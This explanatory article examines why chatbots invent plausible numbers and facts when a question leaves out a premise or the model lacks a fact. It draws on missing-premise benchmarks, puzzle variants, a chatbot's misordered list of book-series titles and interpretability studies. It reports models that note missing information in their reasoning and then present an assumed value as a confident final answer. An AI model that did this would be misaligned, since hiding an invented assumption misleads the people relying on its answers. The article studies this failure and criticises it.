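# Why chatbots invent plausible numbers and facts when a chain of reasoning has a gap

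## What counts as a gap in a chain of reasoning

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, which write text by predicting it a small piece at a time. When a question depends on a number or fact that the model lacks, the model often invents a plausible one and continues as if it had been given. For example, if a user asks how many metres a man runs in a week but doesn't say how often he runs, the model may well reply with a definite number. The arithmetic can be correct even though one of the numbers was invented. Most people call this "hallucination", a word that also covers many other errors.

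### One token at a time

Tokens are small pieces of text, such as short words, parts of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. In an article about the word "hallucination", United Nations University describes the whole process as repeatedly predicting the next most plausible word until there is a coherent-sounding response.

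The probabilities come from training. A new model starts with random weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) and predicts the next token in a piece of text. Each wrong prediction shifts the weights slightly towards values that would have got it right, and after trillions of tokens the predictions are often good. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives an example of a prediction that remains hard. In the sentence "I went out with my friend Mr. ___", the next word is clearly a surname, but the sentence doesn't show which one, so the best guess is "Smith". A model can therefore have strong evidence for what kind of word comes next but almost none for the specific word. It can also write "I don't know", but only if those words are a likely enough continuation.

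A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. For 3 × 3 × 60, it might write that three times three is nine, and then that nine times sixty is 540. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one.

At first, users got such steps by asking for them. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain that developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of reasoning, then let it attempt problems and reward attempts whose results they can verify. This training tends to produce longer chains and self-checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these systems have become mainstream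 since January 2025, and they generate and compare several answers in the chain of thought before giving a final one. Researchers still dispute how much new ability the reinforcement learning adds. Some studies that Hu and colleagues review found that the original model catches up if it gets enough tries at each problem, while others found solutions that the original model never produced.

The written steps in any of these chains may not match the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call a chain that does match "faithful", and Hu and colleagues list unfaithful chains among the known failures of reasoning models.

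### Four kinds of gap

A gap is a point in the chain where the next step needs a value and the model has no sound way to get it. This happens in four ways:

- The question leaves out a premise. How far does James run in a week, if he covers 180 metres each time he goes out?
- The model does not know a fact. What is the birthday of some little-known novelist?
- The model cannot compute a value. What does this program print, when the model has no tool for running it?
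- The figures conflict. How many people live in a town, if one document gives 8,200 and another gives 9,100?

These need different fixes. More knowledge would not help with James, because the problem is in the question. The novelist does have a birthday, and a better-informed model could supply it. OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that models often get facts like this wrong because the facts are arbitrary, with no pattern in the data to learn. Spelling has patterns that carry over from one word to another, but knowing a thousand other people's birthdays would not help a model work out this one.

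Testers have seen something close to the case of the program that the model cannot run. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's documentation for Deep research, a tool that compiles reports from online sources. Testers had noticed chains of thought in which the model hallucinated access to external tools or abilities. If the model writes that it has run the code, the next line needs an output, and there is no real one to copy.

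In the town example, a chatbot can answer 8,200 and name the document that number comes from. It may be the wrong choice, but it has a source. An answer of 8,900 is unsupported because neither document contains that number.

### The missing premise, defined exactly

Only the omitted premise has a neat formal definition. It comes from Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, who needed one in order to build unsolvable test questions. Let P be a set of premises and Q a question. Write F(P, Q) for the set of answers that follow logically from the premises and resolve the question. Now take one premise away and call the remaining set P′. The pair (P′, Q) is a missing premise problem if and only if

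|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

where the vertical bars mean "the number of answers in". With all the premises in place exactly one answer follows. With one removed, the number of valid answers is no longer one.

A two-line sum, adapted from the school word problems that Fan and colleagues used, makes this concrete:

> James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres at each session, and he trains 3 times a week.
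> How many metres does he run in a week?

Only one answer, 540, follows from the premises, so the first condition holds. Without "and he trains 3 times a week", the premises yield only 180 × n, where n could be anything. The answers 180, 360, 540 and 720 all *fit* the remaining premises, but none of them *follows* from them, so F(P′, Q) is empty and the count drops from one to zero. If the problem had mentioned the colour of James's shoes, deleting that detail would have left the count at one, so under the definition it is not an essential premise.

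Counting the answers that follow from the premises also detects contradictory premises. Suppose the problem states that James trains 3 times a week and also that he trains 4 times a week. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so 540 and 720 both follow and the count is again not one. Fan and colleagues define their problem only by the removal of a premise, so their definition excludes conflicting figures. The count would not detect the gap in the novelist's birthday example, because that question has exactly one answer and the missing information is missing from the model.

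Deciding whether a premise is missing also takes judgement about which unstated assumptions a sensible reader may fill in. The sum about James relies on his finishing every sprint and never skipping a session, but nobody would call those gaps. Fan and colleagues had people check the altered school problems and throw out any that were still solvable in some way.

### Three ways to respond

A model given the shortened problem about James can abstain. Fan and colleagues count a reply as abstention only if it explicitly identifies the missing premise and then either declines to answer or asks for what it needs. The model can also give a conditional answer, such as "if he trains three times a week, 540 metres". Or it can write "James runs 540 metres a week", which assumes three sessions without any support from the question. Of these replies, only the last counts as a failure here, because it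 relies on an invented value.

The conditional answer and the invented value contain the same number, but only the conditional answer states the assumption behind it. A reader who knows that James trains twice a week can quickly correct the conditional answer but has no reason to suspect the invented value.

Research on the subject tends to have no category for conditional answers. *Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the model choose between solving, which means taking the information as sufficient, and clarifying, which means stopping to ask for the missing premise. "If he trains three times a week, 540 metres" doesn't quite fit either action. By the letter of Fan and colleagues' rule, it isn't abstention, because it neither declines nor asks. When an abstention rate is low, some of the replies not counted as abstentions could therefore still be usable, though how many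 depends on how the graders handled conditional answers.

A model can easily cross this boundary within a single response. Qiu and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which the model first writes something like "we need to know", then "let us assume", and then calculates at length from the assumption. If the final answer states the assumption, the reader gets a conditional answer, but if the assumption appears only in the chain of thought and the final answer is just "540 metres", a reader who looks only at the answer gets an invented value.

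An invented value can also turn out to be right. A model that fills in "Smith" only because the surname is common will sometimes be correct, but it still invented the name.

### Errors that look similar

If a chatbot answers 450 metres to the full problem about James, it has made an arithmetic error, because the problem supplied every number. Anyone who redoes the multiplication will find the error. Redoing the multiplication does not expose an invented value, because 3 × 3 × 60 is 540 whether or not the problem supplied all three numbers.

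Repeating somebody else's error is different again, because the false detail has a source, even if a bad one. In December 2024 Google's AI overview, the generated summary above the search results, described a nonexistent film called *Encanto 2: A New Generation*, with a plot, two directors and a release date in August 2024. Willison traced the details to a wiki where fans post ideas for imaginary sequels. He had called the result a hallucination, but after some pushback he conceded that it was not a classic one, because the model had summarised the material the system gave it. He still considered it a bug in Google's system as a whole, which seems fair.

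The distinction is easy to draw when the model has the source in front of it, as it did here. When a false number comes from the model's weights, nobody can look up whether it repeats a mistaken web page from the training data or has no source. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, address this by asking the same question repeatedly. A model that learned a common misconception should be wrong in the same way each time, whereas an arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that sets the software's random choices. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. Repetition gives a useful hint but not proof, since a model could produce the same unsupported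 number every time.

### The dispute over names

Mike Caulfield, who devised the SIFT method for checking claims online, thinks the word "hallucination" is no longer useful. In a passage relayed by Willison (2025), he complains that it once meant something made up out of nothing, but people now apply it to "any error or imperfect summary". In his example, Google's AI mode sometimes gave wrong answers about a photograph. Willison notes that those answers correctly summarised online content that contained misinformation.

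The research literature has much the same problem. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 91 papers on text-based models from five major conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% of them defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

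Others object to what "hallucination" suggests. Hallucinating is a fault of perception, and United Nations University points out that a language model doesn't perceive anything. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues for "bullshit", meaning talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. It argues that a man who sees a dagger that isn't there has eyes that normally work, while ChatGPT never tries to represent the world. A column in the trade magazine KMWorld, *On Chat AI and BS*, defends the old word on similar grounds. It says a model produces true and false answers in the same way, so "fabrication" applies to both and doesn't distinguish them. Alexander prefers "guess", which likens the model to a pupil filling in an exam paper and rests on an argument about training. One reader commented at Astral Codex Ten that new names can be used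 to escape a bad reputation.

Researchers disagree about what to call such output. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred "fabrication", while other academics argue for "confabulation". In medicine, confabulation means a false account that fills a gap in memory, with no intent to deceive, which seems close to what chatbots do. Sui, Duede and colleagues favour the term in *Confabulation* (2024), partly because it lets researchers ask whether such output has any value instead of only trying to eliminate it. But its technical definitions conflict, even between two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal of Oxford. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) define a confabulation as wrong and arbitrary, so it may not recur on the next attempt. Kim and colleagues (2026) use the term for an answer that stays wrong under every rephrasing, instruction and sampling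 setting they try, and call an error that some variation corrects a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib answer is a confabulation by Farquhar and colleagues' definition but a semantic illusion by Kim and colleagues'.

Qiu and colleagues coined the term "ungrounded reasoning" for inference that continues without enough information to support it. The term places the fault where the model carries on instead of stopping, and it implies nothing about perception, memory or intent. It fits James and his missing training sessions better than the other names do, but it fits the novelist's birthday less well, because a model can produce a wrong date in a single line with no surrounding reasoning.

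## Word problems with a missing number

The problem about James gives 3 sprints of 60 metres per session but omits the number of sessions a week, n, so his weekly distance can only be written as 180n metres. A chatbot that replies "James runs 540 metres a week" has assumed that n = 3, because 540 ÷ 180 = 3, even if the 3 doesn't appear in the reply. Division finds the assumed value whichever number is missing. If the problem gave 3 sessions a week but left out the length of a sprint, James would run 9 sprints of unknown length, and an answer of 900 metres would mean sprints of 100 metres.

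A conditional answer might read: "If James trains three times a week, he runs 540 metres. For any other number of sessions, multiply that number by 180." An abstention might read: "That depends on how often James trains, which the problem doesn't mention. How many sessions does he do?" Neither takes more work than the invented answer. The conditional answer also gives the reader everything that can be worked out from the problem, since its second sentence is the formula 180n in words.

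### How often models abstain

In April 2025, Fan and colleagues published results for 12 models on four sets of questions like this one. The sets differ in how easily a reader can see that something is missing.

The questions with the most obvious gaps came from SVAMP, a collection of elementary-school math word problems. The researchers shuffled the questions among the stories and kept 300 unsolvable mismatches. In one, a story about Paco eating his cookies is followed by the question of how many pencils "she" has. A program wrote another 50 questions, each requiring the value of a formula such as ln(a + b) without giving a value for at least one of the variables.

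The sprint problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of multi-step school problems. The researchers picked problems with two or three numerical conditions and deleted one at random from each, keeping 582 problems after checking. They chose the last 58 by hand from MATH 500, a set of 500 competition problems. One of these describes a school of 360 people with overlapping classes in calculus, physics and chemistry, and asks how many take physics. If a problem like this is missing one of its counts, a solver has to set up much of the algebra before the gap becomes apparent.

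Five of the 12 models were ordinary chat models and seven were reasoning models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model and one of the 12, graded the replies. The table gives abstention rates for five models on three of the sets and the average length of their replies to the GSM8K problems before and after the deletion.

| Model | Type | Abstention, swapped questions (SVAMP) | Abstention, formulas | Abstention, deleted number (GSM8K) | Tokens per GSM8K reply, intact → deleted |
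|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | chat | 96.3% | 70.0% | 46.9% | 212 → 202 |
| Gemini 1.5 | chat | 99.0% | 20.0% | 54.5% | 156 → 103 |
| o1 | reasoning | 99.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 348 → 838 |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 93.0% | 76.0% | 23.7% | 384 → 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 84.3% | 6.0% | 16.5% | 1,226 → 3,246 |

When a story about cookies ended with a question about pencils, these models nearly always abstained, so they weren't simply reluctant to report missing information. When a single number was missing from an otherwise sensible problem, even o1 abstained only a little over half the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so about one time in six. On intact GSM8K problems, all five models abstained in 1.4% of cases or fewer, so an abstention was a fairly reliable sign of a real gap.

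Competition problems were harder still. GPT-4o abstained on 15.4% of the altered versions, and Google's Gemma 2 on 38.5%. But Gemma 2 also abstained on 11.5% of the intact versions, so some of its abstentions were probably due to the difficulty of the mathematics rather than the missing premise.

Removing a number made the chat models' replies slightly shorter and the reasoning models' replies two to four times as long. Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack critical thinking. Their figures support this much better for R1 and o3-mini than for o1, which has the highest abstention rate in the table on the deleted-number problems. The 12 models also differ in size, data and maker, so the comparison can't show what reinforcement learning does to any one of them.

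R1 was asked "What is the value of a?" with no other information. It wrote thousands of tokens over several minutes and answered 2. Another question asked for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, two Greek letters with some stray brackets. Gemini 1.5 replied that the expression was incomplete without definitions. An open reasoning model called s1.1 tried one reading after another for more than 70 paragraphs, including the number of letters in the word "gamma" and the position of each letter in the Greek alphabet, which would give 3 + 14 = 17. It finally settled on Greek numerals, in which gamma stands for 3 and xi for 60, and answered 63. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the question gives no reason to prefer any of these readings.

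### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A reasoning model that answers 540 has usually detected that something was missing.

Fan and colleagues split each chain of thought into paragraphs and had GPT-4o judge whether each paragraph expressed doubt that the problem could be solved. On the GSM8K problems with a deleted number, 95.5% of R1's replies contained such a doubt, on average around the second paragraph, yet R1 abstained in only 16.5%. At least 79% of its replies therefore contained a doubt but did not end in abstention. All of s1.1's replies contained a doubt, and it abstained in 16.0%.

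The researchers found GPT-4o's verdicts on this unstable and ran each one three times. As a judge, GPT-4o might also have counted any passing "maybe" as doubt about the problem. But a word count suggests that the doubt was real. R1's replies used the words "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times on average when a number was missing, compared with about 4 times when the problem was intact. GPT-4o's own replies contained almost none of these words in either case, and they were shorter when a number was missing.

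In one published example, Kyle paid $19.50 for last year's best-selling book, and the question asks for its original price without giving the discount. GPT-4o replied that it needed the discount and offered to finish the calculation once it had one. R1 noted in its second paragraph that the problem gave no discount, and soon afterwards it raised the possibility that the question was incomplete. It then suggested a "standard" discount of 25%, noted that the problem didn't specify one, and considered sales tax, a trick question and a missing earlier part of the exercise. More than 30 paragraphs in, it used the 25% discount to get $26 (19.50 ÷ 0.75), which it called the most plausible answer "even though it's based on an assumption".

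Qiu and colleagues proposed two measures of this behaviour in April 2026. One, which they call GapRatio, is the share of a reply that comes after the first sign of doubt:

GapRatio = (total tokens − token position of the first doubt) ÷ total tokens

If a reply runs to 1,000 tokens and the first doubt comes at token 400, the ratio is 0.6, or 60%. The other measure, the premise detection rate, is the share of incomplete problems that the model identifies as incomplete. In preliminary tests, ratios exceeded 47.7% and detection rates were below 41%.

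Those headline figures look more like averages than limits. On three of the sets built by Fan's group, a model that hadn't yet had Qiu's special training scored ratios of 0.63 for the swapped questions, 0.43 for the formulas and 0.37 for the deleted numbers. The mean is 47.7%, so the ratio for deleted numbers was well below the supposed minimum. The model detected 49%, 30% and 45% of the incomplete problems, and two of those rates were above the supposed maximum. Even so, it typically wrote a third or more of its reply after noting that something might be missing, and it identified fewer than half of the incomplete problems.

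The ratio measures how long a model wavers, and a model with a high ratio can still reach the right answer. Qiu and colleagues illustrate a high ratio with a chain of thought about Lani, who baked 55 cookies and put them in jars. The task is to find how many cookies are in each jar. Within a few sentences, the model writes that the number of jars is unknown. It tries five jars, which would give 11 cookies each, drops that assumption because the problem doesn't support it, and goes back and forth for a while. It ends by correctly telling the user that the problem can't be solved without more information. The harm comes when a model writes "we need to know," follows it with "let us assume," and then presents the assumption as a fact in its final answer.

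It is uncertain how much of this applies to the chatbots people use in late 2026, because neither study tested that year's leading models. The models that Fan's group tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Qiu's measurements are recent, but the models in those training experiments are small, with about 3 billion weights or fewer.

### When a familiar problem supplies the number

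R1 may have remembered the 25% from its training data. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so the model could have seen the original problem with the deleted line intact. The reply alone doesn't show whether R1 remembered the number or guessed it. The influence of familiar text is easier to see in puzzles, because a model can give the wrong number even when the researcher has left nothing out.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, collected 97 puzzles that appear on many websites and made "unpuzzles" by changing each one as little as possible to make its answer obvious. One of the original puzzles starts with a row of 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes the state of every third one, and so on until 100 people have gone past. How many lockers are open at the end?

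Each locker changes state once for every divisor of its number. Divisors usually come in pairs (12 is 1 × 12, 2 × 6 and 3 × 4), so most lockers change an even number of times and end up closed. Only square numbers have an unpaired divisor, such as the 3 in 9 = 3 × 3, so the lockers numbered with the ten squares from 1 to 100 end up open.

The unpuzzle is easy because it stops after the second person. The first person opens all 100, the second closes the 50 with even numbers, and 50 stay open. Google's Gemini answered 10 to both versions. That number doesn't follow from the shortened question, but it is the famous answer to the original, which looks almost the same.

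All ten models in the main test did worse on the easy versions than on the hard originals, with drops of 13 to 62 percentage points. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the originals and 19.6% of the easy versions. For o1, the figures were 86.7% and 59.8%. The smallest drop was for o3, from 87.6% to 74.2%.

Human readers then checked the answers to the unpuzzles for leftovers from the original puzzles. They found some in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 answers and 38 of o1's. In 31 of GPT-4o's answers and 22 of o1's, the model more or less reproduced the old solution and got the question wrong. Malek and colleagues call this "delirium".

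A model can even follow the old solution when it contradicts a fact given in the question. In a well-known probability puzzle, Linda is a politically active philosophy graduate, and the reader has to judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The answer is the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The unpuzzle includes the fact that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. o1 chose the bank teller and explained at length why adding a condition can never make something more probable, which is correct but answers the original puzzle instead.

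The failure rates should be read with care, because writers were instructed to check that large models got each unpuzzle wrong and to try again if they didn't. The set therefore over-represents easy questions that models get wrong. The researchers also rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in new settings, for example turning colour-changing chameleons into football fans who switch clubs. Every model they tested did better on the rewrites. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%. This fits the idea that familiar wording causes the errors, but the researchers kept a rewrite only if the model that wrote it could also solve it, so the rewritten set favours questions that models get right. The answers that reproduce an old solution step by step are better evidence than either set of percentages.

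The wrong number can also come from the question. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. The answer is 7, because each brother's sisters are Alice and her 6 sisters. In general, if Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, regardless of the number of brothers.

GPT-4o got this right 65% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 43%, averaged over four sets of numbers and three ways of wording the instructions. Most of the other models stayed below 20%, and some never got it right. The most common wrong answer was M, the number of sisters Alice has, which leaves out Alice herself. When she had 4 sisters, even the better models answered 4 more often than 5, so a majority vote over many attempts would have produced the wrong answer.

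The models could count Alice as a girl and add one. When Nezhurina and colleagues kept the same family but asked how many girls there were in total, which is also M + 1, models that had failed the original question answered almost perfectly. Small changes in the numbers also had a large effect. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost never when she had 4 sisters and 1 brother. The experiments don't establish why, but the most likely explanation for the wrong answers is that the answer to "how many sisters" is usually a number already in the text, so the model gives the one it finds there.

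Many of the wrong answers came with a confident, plausible explanation of why the brother has exactly M sisters. The models often still got it wrong when asked to check their work. But o1-preview, an early version of o1 from the same period, solved most versions of the problem nearly every time, including a much harder one about cousins. Its success rate fell below 80% on a version about overlapping circles of colleagues.

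Leaving Alice out is a reasoning error rather than an invented value, since the question contains everything the model needs. But both mistakes look much the same to a reader, who sees a specific number with tidy working above it. To catch either, the reader has to go back to the question and check where each number came from.

### When a default misleads

People fill in unstated details all the time, and a helpful assistant should do the same. In the riddle about Alice, her brother has M + 1 sisters only if all the siblings share the same parents, an assumption Nezhurina and colleagues state in their solution. With half-sisters in the family, the answer could be different. A chatbot that refused to answer until the user confirmed that the siblings share the same parents would be tiresome and no more honest.

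It is acceptable to assume shared parents because almost everyone who asks the riddle has the same family in mind, but there is no such agreement that James trains three times a week. A rough test is to try the values the person asking might have in mind and see how much the answer changes. If James trains twice a week he runs 360 metres, and if he trains four times he runs 720. Kyle's book would have cost $21.67 before a discount of 10%, and $39 if he got it for half price. When the answer changes that much, a reply will mislead most of its readers unless it states its assumption, which takes only half a sentence.

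The objection applies more strongly to the grading. GPT-4o was given only the last two paragraphs of each reply, so it would miss a caveat that came early in a reply that ended with a number. For the GSM8K and competition problems, it could classify a reply as saying that the information was insufficient, giving an answer that matched the original solution, or giving one that didn't. There was no category for conditional answers. Even "180n metres", the correct answer to the shortened sprint problem, would probably count as wrong, because it doesn't match 540 or say that information is missing. For the formulas and the swapped questions, the instructions told the grader to treat a formula with variables as a definite answer, so a model that simplified an expression and left the variables in it would also fail. This may explain some of R1's 94% failure rate on the formulas.

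R1's reply about Kyle's book is a borderline case. Fan and colleagues describe the answer as hallucinated, but the final reply states that it uses a 25% discount and calls this "a common assumption". That is close to a conditional answer, because a reader who knew the real discount could correct it. But R1 had no evidence that 25% is common, and the last line gives $26 as the original price with no "if", which makes the reply worse than a proper conditional answer. Nobody can tell how many similar replies counted as failures without rereading them. The grader could also err the other way, since its instructions would let a reply pass as an abstention if it mentioned the missing information and then gave a guess anyway.

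The test setting probably also encouraged guessing. Almost every school problem has an answer, and the researchers gave the models no hint that these might not. A pupil who found a misprint in an exam might reasonably guess too. But permission to object doesn't always help. Qiu and colleagues show a conversation in which the model was instructed to answer "insufficient information" if anything was missing. The task was to find the remainders when an unnamed integer is divided by 3 and by 5, and add them. The deleted condition was that the integer leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 15, which makes the remainders 1 and 2 and the answer 3. Without it, the model added up all the possible remainders and got 15, though they add up to 13. It was told three times that 15 was wrong and gave 15 again each time.

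That was a single example from a small model, chosen to make a point. For the larger reasoning models, the case against silent defaults rests more on what the models had already written. In nearly all of its replies to the problems with a deleted number, R1 wrote in its chain of thought that information was missing, usually within the first few paragraphs. To give the kind of help described in the objection, it only had to repeat that sentence next to its answer.

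## Book-series facts and the false sense of knowing

When a chatbot invents an answer to a question about a published book, the model lacks the information it needs, unlike in the James example, where the question left it out.

### The Daindreth list

In *Please*, a blog post from February 2026, the economist Brad DeLong disputes the claim that chatbots now rarely hallucinate. He had asked one for the title of the second volume in Elisabeth Wheatley's Daindreth series of fantasy romances. It named *Daindreth's Assassin*, the first volume, and then listed five volumes as context.

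Two other sources support DeLong's own list of the real titles. The *Daindreth's Assassin* page on Hoopla, a library e-book service, describes a five-book series in the same order. Fantastic Fiction's *Elisabeth Wheatley* bibliography also matches, though it adds a related novel, *Bastard's Honor*, as a sixth entry.

| Volume | Chatbot's title | Real title | Where the chatbot's title comes from |
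|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Rise of the Sparrows* | *Daindreth's Assassin* | Borrowed from another author, Sarina Langer |
| 2 | *Daindreth's Assassin* | *Daindreth's Outlaw* | Recalled, but one place late |
| 3 | *Daindreth's Outrider* | *Daindreth's Traitor* | Invented |
| 4 | *Daindreth's Traitor* | *Daindreth's Sorceress* | Recalled, but one place late |
| 5 | *Daindreth's Champion* | *Daindreth's Empress* | Invented |

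All five titles are in the wrong place, but the list follows a pattern. Moving the real list down by one would make volumes two to five *Assassin*, *Outlaw*, *Traitor* and *Sorceress*. The chatbot's list matches this except that it has *Outrider*, which starts with the same syllable, instead of *Outlaw*, and *Champion* instead of *Sorceress*. The shift also leaves no place for *Empress* and no title for volume one.

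The chatbot had already written that *Assassin* was the second volume, so a consistent list had to put another book first. The chatbot put *Rise of the Sparrows* there. This explanation is inferred from the output. Nobody has looked at what happened inside the model, and it may instead have had a garbled version of the whole list from the start.

Why *Assassin* came second at all is even less certain. One possible reason is that the series shares its name with the first book, so text about later books can put the word "Assassin" close to volume numbers other than one. Hoopla, for example, lists *Daindreth's Empress* as part 5 of the *Daindreth's Assassin* series.

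*Rise of the Sparrows* is the first volume of Langer's Ar'Zac series, so it is at least the right kind of book to fill the gap. DeLong could not think of any online conversation that would lead from Wheatley to Langer, and he guessed that fewer than 6,000 web pages mention both Wheatley and Daindreth. He blamed the answer on the lack of a world model.

The chatbot also described *Assassin* as the book where the series shifts from court intrigue to espionage and assassination, and it offered to compare the book's tone with that of *Rise of the Sparrows*. DeLong calls the plot summary invented. The shift certainly is, because the series has no earlier volume.

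All of this comes from one answer, which DeLong published because it was bad. He doesn't name the chatbot or mention whether it could search the web. He doesn't report asking again, so readers can't tell which errors would recur.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

A chatbot that doesn't know the title of the second volume in a series could say so, but sometimes it doesn't. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, proposes a reason. It traces computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

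Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. So the researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million "features". A feature often corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. For each prompt, they mapped which features activated or suppressed which others on the way to the answer. They then turned some features up or down in the original model to see whether its output changed as the map predicted.

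One of the researchers' prompts was the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". Without the chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball", a guess like guessing "Smith" for an unknown surname. When asked the same question in the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

The apology came from a group of features that the researchers label "can't answer". Features that activate for almost any chat prompt activate this group, so refusal seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names increase its activity. With a name like Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the group, and the model replies "Basketball".

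The researchers then changed the features by hand:

| Question | Normal reply | Change to the features | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Turn up "known answer" and "known entity" | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Turn down "known answer" | Sometimes a word such as "Underspecified" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Turn up "known answer" | A hallucinated answer |
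| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he didn't write | Turn down "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declines |

The last two rows matter most for the Daindreth case. Batson is one of the study's authors, and his name was unfamiliar enough for the model to decline. The model credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field by other people. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active for his name, though more weakly than for Jordan's. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers.

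The Daindreth answer fits this pattern. Two of the five titles were real, so the model had evidently learned something about the series, perhaps enough to switch off a refusal but not to give the order of the books. But a chatbot that hardly ever refuses could have produced the same output. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise named people and projects, found that one group of models often answered "unknown", while the other always produced a confident-looking biography. DeLong's unnamed chatbot may therefore lack the default refusal found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

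Even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the explanation is incomplete. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most of the interventions also needed settings far above the features' normal activity, which suggests to Lindsey and colleagues that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples come from that quarter.

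### Earlier evidence from open models

Lindsey's group built on a result from smaller models with public weights. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for a recognition signal in the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 2, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested the models on facts about each one, such as who directed a film. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. A lucky guess could put a name in the wrong group, but they accepted this because they only needed the groups to be broadly different.

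Next they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into features much like Anthropic's. Each feature got a separation score:

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that activated for 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. The researchers wanted a signal for recognition in general, not just of famous films, so they took each feature's lowest score across the four categories and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. They then reversed the subtraction and repeated the process to find an "unknown" feature.

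The resulting pair of features distinguished famous names from slightly altered versions. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine" activated the known feature, while "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the unknown one.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model. They represent its internal state at a given point as a long list of numbers, x, and the feature as a direction, d, in the same space. Steering replaces x with

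x + αd

where α sets the strength of the push. When they pushed towards "unknown", the 2-billion-weight model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It even declined to give the birthplace of the basketball star LeBron James. A push towards "known" lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but some of the results were striking. Asked when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born, the model normally declined. After the push, it described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

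Turning up the "unknown" feature also interfered with recall. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, copy facts associated with a name to the position where the model is about to write its next word. The feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model had learned facts about it. It therefore seems to affect both whether the model can retrieve a fact and whether it refuses to answer.

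The researchers had found these features with tools trained on the base model, before Google tuned it for chat, but the features still controlled refusals in the chat version. They suggest that chat training repurposed a recognition signal that was already there, which would fit Anthropic's account well. But the effects were weaker in the two larger models, and the pushes were about twice the size of the model's internal state at that point. A push that large can change the output even if the model makes little use of the feature on its own. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) re-examines the two Gemma features with this distinction in mind.

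### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A signal for familiar names can help with the Daindreth question only if familiarity goes along with being able to give the correct order of the books. Several studies suggest that one can occur without the other.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a family of Polish models. Even the small ones recognised familiar names, but the model with 1.5 billion weights was poor at answering questions about those names without inventing details. This ability improved steeply with size, up to 11 billion weights. The recognition signal gave similar readings for obscure real names and made-up ones, so it measured whether a name was familiar rather than whether it was real. The paper warns against using the signal to detect hallucinations about familiar names, such as the error in the Karpathy answer.

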